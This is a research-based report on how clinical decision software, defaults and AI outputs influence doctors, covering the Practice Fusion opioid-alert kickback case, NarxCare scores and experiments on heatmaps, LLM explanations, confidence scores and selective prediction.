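Doctors accept defaults largely out of inertia, because changing them would take attention or effort. They accept advice out of trust, because they think the software is probably right. Either can leave a patient with the wrong number of tablets, but only misplaced trust is automation bias in Mosier's strict sense, because a doctor who signs a form without noticing the default quantity hasn't used it as a substitute for her own checking.

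In practice defaults and recommendations overlap, because a doctor may reasonably assume that somebody at the hospital chose 90 days for a good reason. An experiment could separate the effects by telling half of the doctors that the software had picked the pre-filled number at random. Those doctors would have no reason to treat the number as advice, so any remaining effect would come from inertia or anchoring. If the default moved them by 15 points and the other doctors by 20, implied advice would account for about five points.

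Knowing the split would help a hospital choose a remedy. Teaching doctors to be sceptical of software can't do much about a field they never look at. Leaving the field blank and requiring an entry would remove the inertia entirely, but it would also add time to every order and bring back some errors of memory. A blank field doesn't help a doctor who believes a false warning. She needs a quick way to check it, or some idea of how often such warnings are wrong.

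Experience may also protect less against inertia than against bad advice. Senior radiologists could dismiss a false mark because they recognised normal anatomy, but a prescriber's knowledge helps only if she checks the default. A consultant with 30 prescriptions to sign could overlook a pre-filled duration as easily as a trainee, or more easily if she has signed the same form for years.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

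Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic records software and earned part of its revenue from drug companies that paid for alerts. Federal policy had helped create the market. One stage of a US incentive programme required hospitals and clinics to use at least five decision-support interventions to qualify for payments, so doctors had come to expect prompts on their screens.

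The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as accurate, describes how Practice Fusion sold one of these alerts to "Pharma Co. X". A later announcement, *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, identifies the buyer as Purdue, the maker of the extended-release opioid OxyContin. Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses of opioids. In 2013 the two companies discussed software that would screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but they did not pursue it. Practice Fusion instead calculated that a pain alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue.

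Purdue's marketing department funded the project under a $959,700 contract that took effect in March 2016. Its marketers also commented on the design, and extended-release opioids were added to the draft as a treatment option at their request. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

The finished product, which went live in July 2016, had three alerts. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had chronic pain or had repeatedly scored 4 or more out of 10. The third told clinicians to create a follow-up plan and listed nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist and opioid therapy.

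On its own, the menu came close to tool-side zero weight. It listed treatments alphabetically, with opioids sixth, named no brand and preselected nothing. But listing the treatments on equal terms was misleading because they were not equally good choices, and it made extended-release opioids look like an ordinary option rather than a last resort. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that preferred non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and immediate-release over extended-release opioids for patients who were starting them. Staff at both companies read the guideline before the launch and left its recommendations out.

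Purdue, the sponsor, still stood to gain even though no brand was named. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so most of any growth in that market would probably have gone to Purdue. The contract could therefore promise not to encourage the use of any Purdue product while both parties expected Purdue's sales to rise.

The alerts appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion withdrew them in the spring of 2019. According to the Justice Department, clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That difference is weak evidence that the alerts influenced prescribing, because they appeared for patients in pain, whose clinicians would have prescribed more opioids anyway.

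But a display can be worth a million dollars to a sponsor even if it barely changes how each clinician prescribes. In their first five months, the alerts appeared for 7.5 million patients, and the predicted gain of 2,777 patients is about one in 2,700 of those. No doctor could notice an influence that small in her own prescribing, and a trial would need a huge number of patients to detect it.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, as the Justice Department announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted taking a kickback for the pain alert. The settlement also covered 13 other sponsored alerts, but the government's claims about those alerts remained allegations. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges on several conditions, including that an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

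Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the overseer adequate access to information and had failed to replace it when it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a further $200,000 and accepted an 11-week extension, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*. The health department's inspector general reported in *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024) that a former employee received a year's probation and a $20,000 fine for attempting to obstruct the investigation.

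Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies, one of which concerned the payments to Practice Fusion, but was not sentenced until 28 April 2026. The Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* puts the criminal penalties at over $5 billion. But the government had agreed to collect just $225 million in exchange for Purdue settling the thousands of lawsuits against it, according to AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026). Prosecutors charged none of Purdue's employees or owners.

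### A score without a recommendation

Another opioid tool, the commercial system NarxCare, shows clinicians risk scores and appears to leave the decision to them. It draws on state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. When a pharmacist looks up a patient, it displays the prescription history and several scores, including an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999 for the danger of accidental death. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 of the 54 US prescription-monitoring programmes used NarxCare.

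The manufacturer markets the score as a way of "raising awareness" and says that clinicians shouldn't base decisions on it, but its user guides recommend specific actions for different score ranges. A pharmacist who has read a guide has therefore received directive advice, although the screen shows only a number.

A pharmacist who had never seen the guide would still have to decide what a score of 650 means. About 107,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2021, or roughly one in 3,100. Someone at ten times that risk would have about a 0.3% chance of dying in a year, which is serious but far lower than 650 out of 999 suggests. Like an unlabelled mammogram score, the number is easy to misread, and the patient could be denied her medicine as a result.

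The pharmacist also has more reason to refuse than to dispense. If she dispenses the drug and the patient dies, there is a record that she saw a high score. If she refuses, the patient goes home in pain or looks for another pharmacy, and she may never hear about it. McElfresh and colleagues warn that an inflated score could lead a pharmacist to turn a patient away. They note that some clinicians already use the underlying prescription data to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients. A low score can also mislead her into missing a patient who needs help.

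The score may also add little to what the pharmacist can already see, because NarxCare calculates it from prescription records shown on the same screen. Three studies of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan found the score somewhat predictive, but only about as good as simpler checks for warning signs. If a pharmacist notices that a patient has used four prescribers and then treats a high score as separate confirmation, she may be counting the same four prescribers twice.

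A risk score without a directive therefore still steers the pharmacist, because she must choose her own threshold and response, and the easiest response to an alarming number is to refuse the prescription. A recommendation could do less harm than the score alone if it gave her something better to do, such as phoning the prescriber or offering naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.

The Veterans Health Administration's risk tool, STORM, takes roughly this approach. It shows a percentage risk, the factors behind it and guideline-based ways to make the patient safer. Its developers wanted it to help clinicians decide whose cases to review first. It predicts less accurately for veterans who are older, non-white or female. Researchers have used randomised designs to study STORM's effects on patients and care, but nobody had evaluated the effect of NarxCare's score on patients or clinicians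 when McElfresh and colleagues wrote in July 2023. A useful experiment would give pharmacists the same prescription histories with no score, with the score alone, and with the score plus suggested steps, then compare how many appropriate prescriptions they refused.

### Is it acceptable to steer a doctor?

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria argument supports deliberate steering. No order form is neutral, so a hospital may as well set the default quantity to whatever suits most patients. If longer statin prescriptions keep people on a drug that prevents heart attacks, a hospital that knows this and keeps a 30-day default is choosing the worse option.

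Some of the most useful influence on prescribing comes from informing doctors without nudging them. Penn LDI reports that when software showed doctors what a drug would cost the particular patient, out-of-pocket costs fell, by as much as 40% for expensive classes of drug. Much of that effect presumably came from the information itself. The objection to steering applies mainly to influence that remains after the doctor has all the relevant information.

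A good default can also be wrong for a particular patient. Someone who has had side effects from one statin may stop taking another within two weeks and waste most of a 90-day supply. A doctor who doesn't know that the hospital set the 90-day default to change her prescribing has less reason to check whether it fits the patient. The patient might have preferred a shorter trial, but can't object to a default that neither of them noticed.

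Hospitals could meet much of this objection by announcing their defaults and giving the reason next to the field. Disclosure seems unlikely to stop a default that works through inertia, because the doctor still has to delete 90 and type something else. It should mainly weaken influence that depends on trust, especially where that trust is undeserved.

Practice Fusion's staff seem to have understood the difference. In 2014, an internal email warned a salesman that sponsored influence on clinical decisions had legal implications, and contrasted it with a marketing banner. A doctor can discount a banner because she knows it is advertising, but she had no reason to discount the pain alert, which looked like ordinary clinical guidance. Practice Fusion also kept its sales projections out of the written proposal, and the materials it later sent for Purdue's legal review didn't explain the commercial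 purpose. A note beside the menu saying that an opioid manufacturer had paid for it to increase sales would have ruined the product, whereas a note explaining the statin default would probably change very little.

Even an open nudge can harm patients. The Philadelphia hard stop appeared openly in a pop-up window, had no commercial sponsor and addressed a real danger, but it still delayed treatment for patients who needed it. Strom and Schinnar, whose monthly checks found the delays within months, argue that health software has clinical effects and needs testing as drugs do. A hospital that changes a default for every doctor at once, with no comparison group, can see that prescriptions have changed but will struggle to tell whether patients are better off.

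## Do wording, confidence scores and explanations change how far clinicians follow the AI?

Changing how an AI presents its output can make clinicians follow it less. This helps patients only if clinicians reject more of the wrong advice while still taking the right advice, and few experiments measure both. Existing results suggest that changing how much clinicians defer to the AI is easier than making them better at spotting its errors.

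### Recommendations and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether people decide differently when a tool recommends an action than when it only reports a risk. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental-health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

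One group worked without AI. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often for all groups of men, while the biased version suggested it much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either directive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

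The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police in two situations. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both.

| Advice | African-American vs Caucasian | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | AI suggests police vs AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased, directive | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased, directive | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
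| Unbiased, descriptive | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased, descriptive | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Only directive advice from the biased model produced statistically significant disparities between the groups of men. Non-experts who saw this advice had similar ratios (1.55 and 1.72), so clinical training didn't seem to protect against the bias. The last column shows how strongly clinicians followed the AI. If 30% would call the police for a man when the AI doesn't suggest it, an odds ratio of 2.82 means about 55% would call when it does, and 1.57 means about 40%.

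Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement, but the evidence for this is uneven. Going by the published confidence intervals, clinicians clearly followed the biased model less when it only flagged a risk, although the drop in the racial disparity, from 1.54 to 1.12, could easily be due to chance.

Descriptive wording also reduced the unbiased model's influence, from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. It is unclear whether that was a loss, because the researchers measured disparities between groups of men, not whether each decision was correct. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but ignored the biased model's, which may mean that descriptive wording left them room to use their own judgement. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because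 it called for the police more often.

How people respond to AI advice about a mental-health call is weak evidence of how clinicians use AI for scans or prescriptions. Participants could easily judge the danger themselves because the summary gave them, in plain language, all the information the AI had. Radiologists and prescribers can't disregard the output as easily, because radiologists use software partly to find things they have overlooked, and prescribers rely on alerts because nobody remembers every drug interaction. Unease about sending the police to a Black man who seemed harmless may also have warned some participants that the advice was wrong, but a false drug alert gives no such warning sign.

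The two displays differed in more than wording. To signal that a call was safe, the descriptive system showed no flag, whereas the directive one recommended medical help. The Nottingham experiment showed that a missing mark can be the most dangerous output on a mammogram. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with scans or prescriptions.

Changing the stated source of the advice seems to matter less than removing the instruction. In Gaube's experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, the AI label made no clear difference, and physicians with less expertise in the task were particularly likely to agree with the advice.

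### Heatmaps that failed and heatmaps that worked

Unlike softer wording, an explanation might give clinicians a reason to reject one output and accept another. The usual explanation for an imaging model is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. If the model diagnoses pneumonia but the colour lies outside the lungs, the clinician should be suspicious.

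Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The university's own account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, lists 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports the same total, with 226 who saw explanations and 231 who did not. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572, which may include people who didn't complete the survey.

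Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients unaided and six with AI. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the team had deliberately trained others to rely on irrelevant features. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

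| | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. The biased models lowered it by about 11 percentage points without a heatmap and 9 with one, but the difference between those declines was not statistically significant. Most of the decline came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have.

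Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the faulty heatmaps were obvious and was surprised that clinicians didn't notice them. One reason may be that two thirds of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope. To catch the error, a clinician also has to know that the colours show the model's evidence, recognise that the coloured area is irrelevant, and conclude that the diagnosis is unsupported. Hospital physicians who seldom interpret X-rays in detail could fail at any of these steps.

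Radiologists should find the second step easier, and a 2026 experiment on mammograms seems to bear this out. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 examinations in three phases, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with a suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with both the category and a heatmap. The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one. AuntMinnieEurope reports the results for those altered cases, with two radiologists at each level of experience:

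| Readers | Followed the wrong category, AI shown first | Changed a correct reading to match the AI, AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium experience | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High experience | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| All, with heatmaps | 17.8% | 17.2% |

The figures for medium experience are derived from the totals, assuming equal numbers of cases at each level. Both columns are better understood as automation bias, because readers moved towards the AI about equally often in both orders. The team uses that term only for the first column and calls the second "anchoring-related revision bias".

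The heatmaps appeared to halve automation bias. Among the least experienced readers, it fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Among the most experienced, about one altered case in six still led to a biased decision. Accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists probably had not avoided the bias by ignoring the AI altogether.

The heatmaps may explain only part of the halving, because they always came last. By then the radiologists had seen each examination twice, and working with an AI that gave a wrong category in nearly a third of cases could have made them more careful. There were also only 60 altered cases per experience level in each column, half of the examinations were malignant, and some readers would have chosen the wrong neighbouring category without any AI. The halving is therefore an uncertain estimate even for this hospital.

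A more basic problem is that the researchers created the errors by changing the category after the model had produced it, so the heatmap presumably still showed the model's original evidence. If the model had correctly found little of concern but the screen showed "suspicious", the heatmap would conflict with the category, and an attentive radiologist could notice. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may match the wrong answer perfectly.

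That could explain why heatmaps worked in Milan and failed in Michigan, where the models were faulty, though the participants' expertise also differed. An experiment could test these explanations by showing radiologists a model's natural errors, with and without heatmaps, in random order. Until then, a hospital has little reason to expect heatmaps to reveal its own software's errors.

### Explanations in words

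Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which clinicians may find easier to check than patches of colour. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's output on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked unaided, and the rest saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

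Radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group. The bare diagnosis and the ranked list brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither of them statistically significant. The researchers believe that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to recognise when the model was wrong. Their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's are less favourable to this view:

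| Format | Model's own accuracy | Agreement: diagnosis and explanation right | Agreement: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Agreement: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists agreed with it as often when it gave a step-by-step argument as when it gave only a diagnosis. They agreed with it more often when it gave a ranked list. When the diagnosis was correct, they agreed with it slightly more often if the argument for it was wrong. If they had been checking the reasoning, a faulty argument should have led some of them to disagree. They may have compared the diagnosis with their own impression of the images instead.

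Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its diagnoses. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct. But it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong. They point out that this test also removes the patients for whom the format made the most difference.

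The 80% agreement with wrong lists includes readers who would have made the same mistake alone, so the list misled fewer than 80%. The three formats were also wrong about different patients. The list's first item was wrong for seven of the 20, compared with four for the step-by-step format, and the additional errors may have been especially easy to make.

A list could still plausibly mislead clinicians by looking complete. One patient had a melanoma that began in her eye, and the model listed five diagnoses, none of them melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of what might have gone wrong, to argue that people tend to overlook possibilities missing from such a list. This complicates tool-side zero weight, since a hospital might well choose a list as a less directive alternative to a single answer.

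Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed by format. A hospital that asked its staff which display they preferred would probably learn little about which was safer.

Training may not be enough to protect clinicians from a fluent wrong answer either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received the original versions.

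The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors reduced accuracy on the altered ones by about 29 percentage points. Reading the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

As in Dratsch's experiment, no group worked unaided, so some of the 29 points may reflect the loss of useful help. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage, but substantial damage remained.

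### What a confidence score has to mean

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always provides an answer and never indicates uncertainty. Showing a confidence score would seem to fix this, and Dratsch, who ran the experiment with simulated BI-RADS suggestions, told RSNA that displaying the probability of each output could help reduce automation bias.

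The confidence score first has to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 lesions an 87% chance of malignancy, about 87 of them are malignant. Many scores aren't meant to be calibrated. A Transpara score of 87, for example, only places an examination on a scale of suspicion.

Calibration also depends on the patients. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on a set of mammograms in which half the women have cancer, then sells it to a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 do. The correction uses the same odds as Bayes' rule:

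odds in screening = odds shown by the model × (odds of cancer in screening / odds of cancer in the developer's set)

A score of 87% corresponds to odds of about 6.7. In the developer's set the odds of cancer were 1, and in screening they are about 0.006, so the corrected odds are about 6.7 × 0.006, or 0.04, which gives the woman about a 4% chance of cancer. This assumes that cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both groups of women, and a different scanner or population could shift the answer further. A radiologist who took the 87% literally would overestimate the risk about twentyfold, even though the score was perfectly calibrated on the developer's set.

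Even a calibrated score can be useless for catching errors. A model that gave every woman in the programme a 0.6% chance of cancer would be calibrated and would tell radiologists nothing about which women to recall. A common summary measure can hide a worse problem. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* uses an over–under index to measure the calibration of the students themselves:

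over–under index = mean confidence − mean accuracy

Suppose the same index is applied to a model that attaches 95% confidence to half of its outputs and 55% to the rest, but both halves are right 75% of the time. Its mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 75%, so the index is a perfect 0. Yet a clinician who trusted the 95% outputs and checked only the others would accept the quarter of the 95% outputs that are wrong. A confidence score can help her reject wrong advice only if it is lower on the outputs that are wrong.

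The radiologist also has to know what the confidence score refers to. "87% confident" next to the word "benign" could mean that the model's estimate of the chance of cancer is 13%, which most radiologists would consider a reason to act. A plainer display would give the outcome and the comparison group, such as "about 4 in 1,000 women with this result have cancer". The radiologist wouldn't have to convert that figure, but it would be right only if the programme checked it against its own patients.

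Few experiments have tested whether confidence scores help. The histogram in the Michigan pill experiment seems to have made pharmacists more cautious overall, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad.

A trial with language models had a more promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

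The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the physicians effectively got three more opinions on each case. The colours helped them notice when those opinions were unfavourable. Although the display was described as a nudge, most of its effect may have come from this extra information. The trial can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the number or the benchmark figure.

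As in Milan, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Other models should detect a mistake inserted into an otherwise sensible answer fairly easily. They may be much worse at detecting mistakes they would also make, and language models trained on similar text probably share many of those. If the traffic light turned green for a shared error, it would make the wrong advice more persuasive.

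A case that is hard for the clinician can also be hard for the AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Doctors who wrongly changed their decision to match the AI tended to have low confidence, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases. Showing this instability on the display would have warned the doctors when they were most likely to defer to the AI. The researchers proposed testing this but did not do so.

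Without such a warning, clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when decision support was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when using the software, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was correct.

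### Less deference or better judgement?

Researchers need to measure both how often clinicians correct their own mistakes after right advice and how often they abandon correct answers after wrong advice to tell whether a display improves judgement. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both rates for dermatologists. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%).

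The dermatologists gave up correct answers slightly more readily than they corrected wrong ones, so the 85.6% reflects resistance to advice in general rather than to wrong advice in particular. Their accuracy rose a little only because there were many more cases where the AI could correct them than mislead them. Telling them to be more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy, because they were already resisting correct advice.

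By this standard, there is good evidence that descriptive wording reduces deference, but only slight evidence that it improves judgement. Step-by-step explanations seem to raise agreement with correct diagnoses without helping radiologists reject wrong ones. Warnings about the particular case seem most likely to improve judgement, especially when they draw on evidence that the original model didn't use. Heatmaps might improve expert readers' judgement, but the results are inconsistent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which clinicians' reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into their workflow.

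Developers can easily mistake more agreement with the AI for better decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a scoring framework that cut the rate at which clinicians overrode the AI from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% for predictions with 90–99% confidence. The paper describes this as a success for trust and alignment, which it may be if most of the earlier overrides were mistakes. But the rate would also fall if clinicians saw a high confidence score and stopped checking. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting how many overrides were justified.

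## Does hiding the AI's output or showing it later restore independent judgement?

Hiding an AI's doubtful outputs, or showing them only after the clinician has decided, only partly restores independent judgement. Clinicians who learn that an output has been hidden still decide somewhat differently than they would have alone. Those who commit to an answer before seeing the output may be harder to mislead, but they can also keep a wrong answer that the AI would have corrected.

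### How selective prediction works

In selective prediction, the system shows outputs that are likely to help and withholds those that are likely to mislead. After the model makes a prediction, a second step estimates whether showing it would do harm, usually because the prediction is uncertain or probably wrong. The clinician then sees either the prediction or a message that leaves the decision to her.

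Developers have mostly evaluated this design by simulation. They collect the model's answers and clinicians' unaided answers to the same cases, then calculate what the two would have achieved together. The simplest version uses the AI's answer when the system shows it and the clinician's answer otherwise. For example, if the system shows its output for 80 of 100 patients and is correct for 72 of them, and clinicians working alone were correct for 12 of the other 20, the simulated accuracy is 84%.

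Those 12 correct answers came from clinicians who had no AI. The simulation assumes that clinicians give a withheld output zero weight, so they would have answered the same way after reading "the model defers to you".

### A test with 259 clinicians

The Michigan team that had tested heatmaps on faulty models also tested this assumption, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 259 clinicians, most of them hospital physicians, from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The model scored each disease separately from 0 to 100, so the system could show two scores and withhold the third.

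Each clinician assessed nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the deferral message in place of the scores judged harmful. Clinicians estimated how likely each disease was and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. The table covers only the disease predictions that the system was set to withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

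| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the scores got rid of the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the diseases that needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the mostly wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

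The results for diagnosis are more encouraging. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the team had registered in advance, recovered almost completely. The 55% for treatment may also be too low, since error rates of 41% and 42% for the two kinds of error imply an accuracy of 58% to 59%. The figures presumably differ because the researchers estimated each with a separate statistical model. They compared each AI condition only with no AI, so they didn't test whether withholding the scores was significantly better than showing them.

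### Why a withheld score still had an effect

The researchers suggest two causes. First, clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. To guard against this, the survey made them confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue, but they may not have kept this in mind with every patient. The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think mainly about heart failure.

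The diagnostic results fit the first explanation fairly well. Clinicians missed 7 percentage points more of the diseases that were present than when they worked alone, and wrongly diagnosed 7 points fewer of those that were absent. This would happen if they treated the message as mild evidence against the disease. But neither change was statistically significant, and false positives for treatment did not fall.

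The order of the cases may also have contributed, because the unaided patients always came first. If clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on, false negatives would have risen in both AI groups, and they did, by almost the same amount. A third group that assessed all nine patients without AI would have shown how much of the increase was unrelated to the AI.

Withholding scores seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used decision support before. Among the 181 who reported no such experience, false negatives for treatment rose from 30% unaided to 43% when the system withheld its scores. Among the 78 who reported some, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%. Perhaps experienced users know that a missing score is not a negative result. But the comparison was exploratory and had no significance tests, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians.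 The groups also differed much less on diagnosis, where false negatives rose by 8 points in one and 5 in the other.

The meaning of "experience" is also unclear. The paper describes these groups as AI-experienced and AI-naive, but the survey question was whether clinicians had used a "clinical decision support tool", with no mention of AI. About 70% said no, although nearly all US hospitals have some form of decision support. Many of those who said no had probably dismissed hundreds of drug alerts without thinking of them as decision support.

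### Choosing what to hide

Jabbour and colleagues decided which predictions to hide by comparing them with the patients' known diagnoses. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the selection. A hospital doesn't yet know the diagnosis, so it would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty. Such a system would hide some good predictions and show any errors the model made confidently. Clinicians who knew that the system hid doubtful outputs might then trust those errors more than they otherwise would.

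The experiment could barely test for that, because the scores that stayed visible were 91% accurate. On those predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% when the system withheld the other scores. So clinicians still benefited from good advice when some scores were missing.

Selective prediction withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. If these results are combined and each prediction counts once, it had the highest treatment accuracy, at roughly 77%, compared with 75% with every score shown and 73% without AI, although accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as equally serious errors. A simulation that assumed clinicians treat withheld cases as they would without AI would have overestimated the accuracy of selective prediction by about 1.5 points.

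A hospital could instead hide all of a patient's scores whenever one of them looked doubtful, which would avoid drawing attention to the remaining diseases. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong output. But in the hospital cases, the 28 withheld predictions belonged to 23 patients who also had 41 others, most of them correct. Hiding everything for those patients would remove more correct predictions than wrong ones.

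### AI alongside or AI second

Changing the order of reading keeps all of the AI's output but controls when the clinician sees it. She might see it before she opens the images, as with a worklist tag, or alongside them, which radiologists call concurrent reading. Or she might record her own opinion first and then use the AI as a second reader.

Many studies of AI assistance can't show which reading order is best because every reader follows the same one. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, for example, six radiologists always read each set of chest X-rays unaided and then again with software in the same sitting. Any improvement could come partly from the second look, which the researchers acknowledge they did not control for.

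Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, directly compared showing the AI's output from the start with showing it later. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding, and a red triangle marked those that scored 60% or more.

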